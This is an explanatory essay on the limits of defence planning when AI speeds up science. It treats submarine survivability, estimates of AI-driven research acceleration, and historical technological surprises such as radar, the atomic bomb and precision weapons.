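# Limits of Defensive Preparation Against Novel Weapons from AI-Accelerated Science

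## How defences are planned, and why faster science strains them

Defence planning means deciding which attacks a state should prepare for, then buying the equipment and training the people to meet them. Most of it starts from a list of weapons that rivals have or are building, such as ballistic missiles, nerve agents or quiet submarines. Intelligence agencies and military staffs draw up the list, estimate how good each weapon will become, and ask what would stop it. A listed threat is a kind of weapon that the defender has named and planned against. Every other kind is an unlisted threat, including weapons that somebody thought of but judged too distant to matter. Researchers at a weapons laboratory and at AI companies have recently asked how well this method would work if a rival used AI to do much of its science and so developed weapons decades before anyone expected them.

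Against listed threats, states mostly buy specific defences, which are measures that work against one kind of weapon, such as a vaccine for one virus or an interceptor that can catch only one class of missile. These measures can work extremely well against their intended target and still be nearly useless against anything else. Planning has become somewhat less tied to specific adversaries over time. In its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon said it would think more about how an adversary might fight than about who the adversary would be. But planners still have to specify a way of fighting before states can buy defences against it.

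The list has to reach far into the future because military equipment lasts a long time. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that major American systems such as the F-35 fighter, the new land-based nuclear missile and the Columbia-class submarine may serve until late in this century. Whoever approves such a system is relying on a forecast of what rivals will be able to build over its whole life, based mainly on how fast science has moved in the past.

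Deterrence depends on the same assumption. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Good air defences, for example, may persuade a rival that its bombers would not get through. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The defender need not stop the attack, but enough of its forces must survive to strike back. A new weapon can undo deterrence by denial by getting past the defences, and deterrence by punishment by finding the retaliatory forces before they can act.

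### Two paces that planners expect to match

Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote their paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They argue that defence planning has relied on a country developing its defences about as fast as science gives its rivals new options. When this holds, a submarine that takes a decade to build still enters service in roughly the world its designers foresaw. They think AI speeds up science but not procurement. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about institutions in general, which already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

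Generous and colleagues illustrate how badly a forecast can miss by imagining an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who assumes the pace of that time will continue.

Their best example is protein structure prediction, which matters for biological defence. In CASP, a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, the field would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's prediction system, AlphaFold, achieved in 2020. The comparison is solid because CASP's judges check each prediction against a structure that experimenters have measured but not yet published.

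Generous and colleagues use weather simulation as a stand-in for the complex physics simulations behind modern weapons. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs about 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a gain of between fifteen and sixteen doublings. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, hardware alone would have delivered that gain only around 2045. This example needs more care because FourCastNet was trained on decades of weather records, and the designer of a new kind of weapon has no comparable archive of data. Generous and colleagues also acknowledge that the speed-up varies widely between applications.

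How much AI has sped up the discovery of new materials is contested. Google DeepMind researchers reported nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds in 2023, equivalent to about 160 years of discovery at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. These are computer predictions, however, and the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who reviewed the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024, found little in it that was at once new, credible and useful. The count is therefore weak evidence of how soon anyone will have better armour or a better stealth coating.

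Generous and colleagues chose all these fields because AI had done well in them. They describe AI's effect on science as uneven, and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge in late 2025, AI had produced no breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The examples show only that a sensible projection can be wrong by half a century in a particular field, but that is still a problem for planners because nobody knows beforehand which field it will be.

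They expect more such cases partly for economic reasons. Suppose half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, try to break codes by finding a new way to factor large numbers. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, for about a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. At those prices, a search makes sense even if each attempt is a million times less likely to succeed than the human team's. This works only where answers are cheap to check. Generous and colleagues think that a dozen or more military problems qualify, including designing shaped charges and identifying undersea vehicles. They want the government to run such searches itself to learn what a rival might find.

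### The Columbia-class submarine

The Columbia class of submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles, shows what the mismatch could mean for a single system. Submarines give a state a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, for as long as nobody can find them. Formal construction of the first boat began in 2020 and, under the March 2025 schedule, will finish in 2031. The Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Quick modifications may not solve the problem, since even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and Generous and colleagues doubt that credible modifications exist for every weakness AI might find.

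*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a numerical example of the danger. (Jason Pruet is also an author of the Los Alamos paper, so the two are not independent.) In the example, AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The next ten years would then yield a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so the sensors of 2040 would be those that planners had expected in 2130. That is fifty years after the last of the twelve boats is due to retire, which implies a retirement date of about 2080. In 2040, that boat would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

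The same arithmetic gives an earlier and perhaps more useful date, when research reaches the level once expected for 2080. If research runs at *m* times its old pace from 2030 on, that date is 2030 + 50/*m*. A tenfold speed-up puts it in 2035, four years after the first boat is due. Even a doubling puts it in 2055, well inside the boats' service life, so the worry does not depend on the larger speed-up.

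The effect of faster science depends on what the research finds. A century of ordinary progress might leave submarines nearly as hard to detect as before, while one lucky discovery might make them much easier to find. Pruet and colleagues mention one way this could happen. Superconductors make extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance around a metal hull, but they need deep cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be far easier to use at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, though as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

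The example also does not require the United States to be behind, because the hull ages at the same rate whoever makes the discovery. The defender is worse off if only the rival speeds up, because it then also no longer knows what is possible. A scientific lead is how far one side's research is ahead of the other's, measured in years of progress at a stated pace. If a rival works at ten times the old pace for five years while the defender stays at the old pace, the rival does fifty years' work to the defender's five and gains a lead of forty-five years.

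Pruet and colleagues assume the factor of ten for the sake of argument and don't forecast it. They quote people who disagree about whether AI will speed science up or slow it down. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold speedup. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if good predictions from wrong theories keep researchers attached to those theories longer.

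### How research might gain a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most explicit derivation of a tenfold speed-up. It starts by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. For AI, the paper multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability had been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year. That is growth of 2,400 per cent a year, 600 times the human rate.

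While AI does only a small share of research, even rapid growth in its research effort barely raises the total. The total starts to rise quickly once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought fairly likely within a decade or two. They give two scenarios for the following decade. In the conservative one, developers can no longer scale up training and other gains slow somewhat, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, AI also improves its own software, and its research effort grows a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

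Technology would advance by much less than that, because research has diminishing returns of two sorts. Economists speak of "fishing out" when the easy discoveries go first and each further step takes more work. They speak of "stepping on toes" when many people work at once and partly duplicate or obstruct each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model that contains both. In its usual form it reads

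d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^φ

where *A* is the stock of technology and *R* is research effort. A φ below 1 stands for fishing out and a λ below 1 for stepping on toes. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years, or close to one doubling a year. (This 600 has nothing to do with the ratio of growth rates above.)

The increase in research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose effort has been growing at 4 per cent a year, with technology growing at the steady rate the model then implies, and effort switches to a faster constant growth rate. If researchers never get in each other's way (λ = 1), effort must increase about 900-fold. If doubling the number of researchers adds only about 40 per cent to their output (λ = ½), it must increase about 27,000-fold.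 The conservative forecast of a ten-million-fold increase is far above both figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse also add a factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still judge a century in a decade more likely than not.

So diminishing returns are probably not the estimate's weakest point. The estimate depends more on the assumptions that AI can match human researchers at nearly all their thinking work and that abundant AI reasoning can make up for experiments that can't be sped up.

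The century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply enough progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still. Undersea sensing could therefore barely advance during such a decade.

### The pace of AI research at the end of 2026

The estimate dates from March 2025, and evidence on AI's own progress has mostly supported it since. MacAskill and Moorhouse drew on the trend in what METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), its original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From that trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that models would take on many month-long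 tasks within three to six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the older pace they would have reached about seven hours. If the new pace continues, the horizon will reach a working month around September 2027, half a year before the earliest date in the 2025 estimate.

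The doubling time in this trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

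There is also a direct estimate of AI speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence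 against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops extra AI labour from helping at all, though he thinks the shortage could still become a constraint later.

It is unclear how far any of this carries over to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Tasks that call for judgment are harder still. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But newer models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it on that task within a year, so such weaknesses may not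 last long enough to plan around.

Mathematics has moved fastest. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Less than a year earlier, Generous and colleagues had written that no theory could predict what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover. A tenth of that number was enough to solve Navier–Stokes, a problem where a machine can check the answer.

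Fast progress in mathematics and software does not by itself show fast progress in weapons. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the air around a missile and the water around a submarine, but a proof that they can produce infinite speeds under a specially constructed force does not give an engineer a better design for either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability but cautioned that the acceleration may not be general. Its data come mainly from programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error.

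For some weapons there is almost no gap between the discovery and a usable weapon, because the weapon is mathematics or software, such as a method of breaking a cipher or a program that finds and exploits flaws in a rival's networks. For these, the evidence from late 2026 can be taken almost at face value. With a submarine detector, someone still has to make the material, build the sensor and get enough sensors into the water after the discovery.

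## What is unknown in a technological surprise: radar, the atomic bomb and precision weapons

A navy may understand the physics behind a rival's submarine detector, and even have a small research programme on the subject, without knowing that the rival can find its submarines. Most technological surprises are partial in this way, and what a defender could have done beforehand depends on what it did not know.

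*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), defines a strategic surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates the assumptions behind core plans, changes a whole strategic domain and so requires a major response. This definition covers much more than weapons. Its examples include asbestos, which many industries used before anyone knew that it caused cancer, and Facebook, which grew from a site for students into a main source of news. The definition also depends on what governments do afterwards, and Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that this makes the label somewhat discretionary. This is a problem for defence planning, because a weapon that makes a government's plans worthless might not count as a strategic surprise if the government fails to respond.

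A simpler definition of technological surprise leaves out the response. In the narrower, military sense, it is a rival's new device, method or use of technology that invalidates the assumptions behind the defender's plans. The technology can be old. In Ukraine, soldiers turned hobby drones designed for aerial photography into artillery spotters and small bombers, and armies had to rethink how they hide and move.

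Surprise attack is a different problem from technological surprise and has a much larger literature. The weapons may be familiar, but the victim misjudges whether, when or where the enemy will use them. Betts (1982) argued in *Surprise Attack* that the victims had usually received plenty of warning. Stalin had many reports of German plans to invade in 1941, but believed he could avert the attack by avoiding provocation. Better intelligence would not have helped much, because the problem was how leaders used the intelligence they had. In a technological surprise, the defender may already be at war and expecting an attack that night, but still have nothing that works against it.

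An attack can be a surprise in both its timing and its weapons. American officers had long thought Pearl Harbor, which is about 40 feet deep, too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, which plunge before they level out. The Japanese navy solved this with wooden fins that kept the torpedoes near the surface. Warning of the date would have let the Americans man their guns, but they would also have needed to take the torpedo threat seriously to put nets around the battleships.

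### Five gaps in a defender's knowledge

The US Defense Intelligence Agency sorts technological surprises into four types, which the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, also uses. They are a major scientific breakthrough, the revelation of secret work, faster progress than anyone expected, and a new use of existing equipment. The types overlap a good deal. A secret programme can make a breakthrough and also finish early. For someone deciding how to prepare, it is more useful to ask what the defender did not know. There are five possibilities:

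- the scientific principle, for example that metal reflects radio waves;
- whether anyone can make a working weapon from it;
- when a rival will have the weapon;
- how the rival will use it, and in combination with what;
- how many the rival can build and field.

Planners can list a weapon as a possible threat only if they know the principle behind it. If they lack any of the other four pieces of knowledge, they can still list it, though they may get its date or use wrong.

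The attacker may not know some of these things either. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, points out in War on the Rocks' *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* that submarines with modern sensors and weapons have never fought each other and stealth aircraft have never been in a dogfight. Both sides know the principles and own the equipment, but neither knows how well its own will work against the other's.

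### Radar

Radar's principle was half a century old when the Second World War began. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1886 and 1887 that objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, used the effect to detect a barge on the Rhine. He offered his device to prevent ship collisions, but hardly anyone wanted it. In the 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries developed radar separately, each largely unaware of the others' progress.

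British work on radar began in 1935, when the government asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could serve as a death ray. While showing that they could not, his staff realised that an aircraft would reflect enough of a radio signal to reveal its position. Britain badly wanted to avoid a repeat of the German air raids of the First World War, and within five years it had a chain of early-warning stations, called Chain Home, along its coast.

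German radar was in most respects better engineered. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis by a US Air Force officer, compares the two programmes. German sets were smaller and more accurate, and worked on wavelengths as short as 50 centimetres, while Chain Home used 12 metres. (The National Academies give Britain the lead in both range and accuracy. That is right about range, which mattered most for early warning, but hard to defend on accuracy.)

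Britain's real advantage was the central control system it connected to its radar. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding's Fighter Command fed reports from the radar stations into this system and used it to tell fighter squadrons when to take off and where to go, so Britain did not need to keep fighters in the air all day. The radar equipment was cheap for what it did. All the sets Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about £10 million, as much as one battleship.

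The Germans had most of the clues to Britain's radar network. Before the war, Lufthansa aircraft photographed Britain on supposed weather flights. In the summer of 1939 an airship flew along the coast to listen for radar, but its receivers covered only the short wavelengths that German sets used. Other listeners picked up the British 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's signals service, could not believe that anyone would use so long a wavelength for radar. In July 1940, as the main bombing campaign opened, the Luftwaffe's survey of British air strength left out the radar network.

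Germany understood the principle of radar and knew from its own sets that it worked. It failed to recognize how Britain was using radar, partly because its own sets, which were better, had given it a fixed idea of what radar looked like. The British made a similar mistake. In 1939 a German scientist sent the British embassy in Oslo a letter describing German military research, including radar, and the service ministries dismissed it as disinformation. British scientists could not convince the ministries otherwise until 1941, when they intercepted signals from particular German radars.

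Brow estimates that the British advantage lasted about nine months of 1940. That seems generous, since the Battle of Britain lasted less than four months. The advantage ended once British bombers began to attack Germany in strength and the Germans built their own radar-directed air defence. That defence worked well until 1943, when the British blinded it with chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false echoes.

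#### Centimetric radar and the U-boats

A later generation of radar was a worse surprise for Germany. Submarines of the time had to surface to recharge their batteries, usually at night, and British aircraft at first hunted them with radar on a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. From the autumn of 1942, U-boats carried a receiver called Metox, which detected the radar and gave the crew time to dive.

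By then Britain had the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful radio pulses at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. John Randall and Harry Boot had built one at the University of Birmingham in February 1940. Radar at that wavelength fits into an aircraft and can detect a small object on the sea, and the German Metox receiver could not pick up its signals. Aircraft with the new sets began hunting U-boats in early 1943. In May Germany lost about forty boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. Radar was one of several causes, as the Allies were also reading German naval signals and had more escorts and long-range aircraft than before.

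Even here, Germany already knew the principle. The German engineer Hans Hollmann had patented a magnetron with several cavities in the 1930s, but according to a history of radar that Brow quotes, lack of military interest held back German work on such devices. In February 1943 a British bomber carrying a 10-centimetre set crashed near Rotterdam, and German engineers had its magnetron to examine three months before the worst losses at sea. But the bomber had used its radar to find cities, and the German navy spent much of that summer suspecting that Metox was giving off a signal that led aircraft to the boats. It ordered captains to switch the receivers off. Receivers for the new wavelength reached the U-boats in the autumn, about seven months after the aircraft had started using it. Germany spent some of that time designing and building a receiver, and some working out what was happening.

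### The atomic bomb

Physicists published the principle of the atomic bomb just before they had reason to keep it secret. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in a German journal that uranium hit by neutrons yields much lighter elements. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting and releasing a great deal of energy. Other laboratories soon found that each split frees more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. By the end of the year physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission.

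Specialists in every major power could see that a bomb might be possible, but they disagreed about what it would take to build one. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that it could be done but would need the entire efforts of a nation. In the autumn of 1940 Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, told colleagues that a bomb would cost about as much as the largest Soviet hydroelectric plant. Brow, drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes, describes this estimate as too low by several orders of magnitude. The American project cost about $20 billion in 1996 prices. German officials decided in 1942 that they could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and a group of Japanese physicists and naval officers concluded in 1943 that no country could.

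Japan therefore knew the principle of the atomic bomb when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Its experts had been wrong about whether a rival could finish one during the war, and after the attack its leaders did not know how many the United States had. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the chief of the naval staff, accepted that the Americans might have an atomic bomb but argued that they could not have many. He was right in the short run. After the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August, the next bomb would not have been ready for more than a week, and production would then have been about three a month. The number mattered a great deal to Japan's decision on whether to surrender, because the country had already suffered a raid as deadly as Hiroshima in March, when nearly 300 bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. A single aircraft could now kill as many, as often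 as the United States could supply the bombs.

Japan had no countermeasure to the atomic bomb, and no other country could have supplied one. A bomber carrying an atomic bomb is as easy to shoot down as any other, but air defences had never needed to stop every aircraft. If a defence destroys one bomber in ten on each raid, only about 4 per cent of crews survive thirty raids, and no air force could sustain those losses for long. But the same defence lets through nine atomic bombs in ten. Japan was also saving fuel, and no longer sent fighters against groups as small as the three aircraft that flew to Hiroshima. It announced its surrender on 15 August, after the second bomb and the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

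#### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union responded by building its own atomic bomb, which it tested on 29 August 1949. This time the surprise fell on the United States, which understood the weapon but did not know when the Soviet Union would have one or how many it would have.

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the first Soviet atomic test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but the document they cite gives different dates. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July 1948, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, named mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test therefore came ten months before the earliest date and a little under four years before the most probable one. General Leslie Groves, who had run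 the American bomb project, was much further off, expecting the American monopoly to last at least twenty years.

Hillenkoetter erred in the other direction when he defended his agency. He told a congressional committee that October that the estimate had been off by only a few months. That was roughly true of the earliest date in the estimate, but the committee's chairman then read out the later date given as most probable.

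US analysts' estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb got worse as they worked on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimate from October 1946, when they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next two years they increasingly favoured 1953. They believed that Western export controls were slowing Soviet factories, and they relied on prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the country had little good uranium ore. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys did not show.

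Good evidence contradicted the surveys. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States was then producing three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Thirty tons was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. At that monthly rate, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium the CIA thought it had in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the ore could not support so large a programme, when they could equally have concluded that there was more ore.

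A cruder, worst-case calculation that the analysts made in June 1947 came closer. They judged that the Soviet Union was at best where the United States had been in December 1942, when its first small reactor ran, and assumed that it would now advance at the American pace. The Americans had needed thirty-one months from that point to their first test, which put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950. The analysts called this the absolute lower limit, but the first Soviet test came about four months earlier. Unlike the Americans, the Soviet scientists had an official report on the American project, published in 1945, and knew for certain that a bomb would work. They also had spies, who saved them a year or two according to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive.

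The memorandum of July 1948 also underestimated how many bombs the Soviet Union would have. It projected at most fifty in 1955 if the first came in 1950. Estimates published much later in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put the 1955 stockpile at about 200.

One American preparation did not depend on predicting the date correctly. In 1947 the Army told its air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, and an interim version was working routinely by the spring of 1949, a year before the earliest date in the forecast. Its first 111 alarms all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The 112th came on 3 September, when a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Analysis of the dust showed that the bomb had used plutonium. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring the Americans on, and probably did not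 know that they could detect it. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's analysts, who had little contact with the agency's scientific side, had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The monopoly had lasted four years, and American superiority in numbers lasted much longer. In 1960 the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 354. The United States responded to the test in part with a large military build-up, which the interagency report NSC 68 proposed in April 1950. Stalin grew more confident and agreed to North Korea's plan to invade the South.

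### Precision weapons

Guided bombs were never much of a secret. Germany sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with a radio-controlled one in 1943. The American laser-guided bomb, which changed air warfare, follows the reflection of a laser beam pointed at the target by an aircraft or soldier. The US Air Force first tried it in combat in 1968, eight years after the first laser.

Starting in 1965, the United States flew hundreds of sorties against the bridge at Thanh Hoa, in North Vietnam, and lost several planes without bringing it down. In May 1972, in a famous demonstration of precision weapons, a small force with laser-guided bombs brought down one of its spans. Soviet officers learned of the attack, as could anyone who followed the war.

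Soviet military theorists worked out what such weapons would mean, in some respects before the Americans did. In the 1970s, American planners sought to stop a much larger Soviet tank force without nuclear weapons by combining guided weapons with stealth aircraft, better sensors and communications networks. This programme is now known as the second offset strategy. Soviet writers called the combination of long-range sensors and accurate missiles a reconnaissance-strike complex. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that such conventional weapons were coming close to nuclear weapons in their effect. American analysts who began writing about a "revolution in military affairs" in the 1990s were building on his school's work.

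Ogarkov understood the principle and use of precision weapons and roughly when they would arrive, but this helped him little. He told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two, because modern weapons depended on computers and Soviet society had hardly any. The Soviet Union did build guided weapons, but it lacked the electronics industry to make them as good as American ones or to link them together. A longer list of threats would not have helped a defender in his position.

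The test came in 1991 against Iraq, whose army and air defences followed Soviet models. After a long air campaign, the American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground war. The US General Accounting Office later found that guided munitions made up only about 8 per cent of those dropped in the air campaign but 84 per cent of the cost. The speed of the victory surprised the coalition as well. American planners had prepared for thousands of deaths, but fewer than 150 Americans died in action.

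It is hard to say how much of this the new weapons achieved. The coalition dropped more than ten unguided bombs for every guided one. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so effective because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as leaving their tanks badly dug in and unguarded. In his view, a more skilled army would have suffered far less. If he is right, part of the apparent technological surprise was due to a difference in competence.

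The advantage over weaker opponents lasted for decades. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, about two-thirds of its munitions were guided. Brow dates the end of the American lead in stealth, the companion technology to guided weapons, to 2002, but mainly because a Washington research group published its first papers on the problem that year. Serbian forces had already shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999 with an old Soviet missile, helped by American pilots' repeated use of the same routes. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the broader response by China and Russia. China studied the American victories and adopted much of the same technology to keep American ships and aircraft far from its coast. Russia gave nuclear weapons a bigger role, as the United States had done in the 1950s.

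#### Jamming and decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine showed how much faster an advantage can disappear when the opponent has its own electronics industry and is under fire every day. Many newer guided weapons navigate by GPS. Engineers had known for decades that a modest transmitter can drown out the satellites' signal, which is very faint by the time it reaches the ground.

Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, was one of the weapons that Russian jamming made less accurate. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported confidential Ukrainian assessments that also put the success rate below 10 per cent, but described a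 slower decline, over some months. On Patt's figures, the average number of shells needed for each hit rose from about 1.4 to 17, which at roughly $100,000 a shell raised the cost of a hit from about $140,000 to $1.7 million.

Decoys work against any form of guidance because they mislead the attacker about what to aim at. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted them, and Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks.

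Jamming and decoys did not make precision weapons useless. Jamming satellite signals does not affect a laser-guided bomb, and engineers on both sides kept changing their receivers. But Russia's answer to Excalibur did not require new science or an equivalent shell. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had tried to equal the American system, which was far harder than disrupting one part of it.

### Whether public science makes the next surprise foreseeable

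In each of these cases the scientific principle was in print years before the weapon mattered. The same is true of stealth. American engineers based their designs on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, which the Soviet authorities had let him publish. In *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise*, Kim distinguishes between surprises that an army expected but had not prepared for in time and those it half noticed while preparing for something else. Neither description fits a weapon that nobody had thought of. Langan Riekhof and Lin think a wholly new technology is now less likely to surprise anyone, because research is open and papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning.

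The conclusion looks stronger in hindsight than it would have at the time. Very few published principles lead to decisive weapons, even though nearly every decisive weapon may have relied on one. In 1935, death rays had the same standing as radar. More recently, the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. The physics was sound and officials had called the gun revolutionary, but the Navy gave up in 2021 because the barrels wore out and ships could not supply enough power. A defender who prepared for everything in the journals would have spent a great deal on defenses against weapons like this one.

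Open publication also does little to prevent surprise among people who don't read the research. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it shocked American officials but not most AI researchers. The company's progress had been visible in its publications. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the officials' lack of contact with researchers and a general assumption that good AI required the most advanced chips. This failure was much more like Martini's mistake about wavelengths than a shortage of information.

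A more serious objection is that this history comes from a time when science was slow and rivals shared it. The physicists of the 1930s had studied at the same few universities and wrote for the same journals. Even so, fission became public partly by luck. If Hahn and Strassmann had made their discovery two years later, they would probably have kept it secret. By 1940 American physicists were holding back their papers. In early 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium and found that it undergoes fission, which opened a second route to the bomb. They did not publish until 1946. A country whose AI systems do most of its research would have even less reason to publish, because it would not depend on foreign colleagues to check results and would have fewer scientists who need publications for their careers.

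The usual reply is that the defender can discover whatever a rival discovers, because secrecy cannot change physics. The strategist Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote, wrote in 1987 that "given the universal logic of science", more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed. He added that it is prudent to assume the enemy knows as much as oneself. The history of plutonium supports his view. In 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, working in Berlin without access to the American results, reasoned that a reactor would produce a new element that could serve as an explosive.

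But von Weizsäcker was about as far along as the Americans. Handel's rule describes rivals of similar scientific strength, and is little guide to a rival that is decades ahead. A tenfold speed-up would give an attacker a forty-five-year lead within five years, as if a defender with the science of 1900 faced an attacker with the science of 1945. Hertz's experiments were already in the textbooks, so a good physicist of 1900 who heard that the enemy could see aircraft through cloud might well have guessed that radio was involved, though the aircraft themselves would have surprised him. He could not have built a radar set, since nobody had yet invented the electronic valve, but he could have thought of scattering metal in the air to disrupt the enemy's.

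He could not have explained the atomic bomb. Physicists had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier, and would not find the atomic nucleus until 1911 or the neutron until 1932. He could have measured the radiation at Hiroshima and recognised what kind it was, but without those later discoveries he could not have said what the bomb was made of, how many more the enemy was likely to have, or what sort of factory to look for.

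## Specific defences and general adaptive capacity: how to divide a budget

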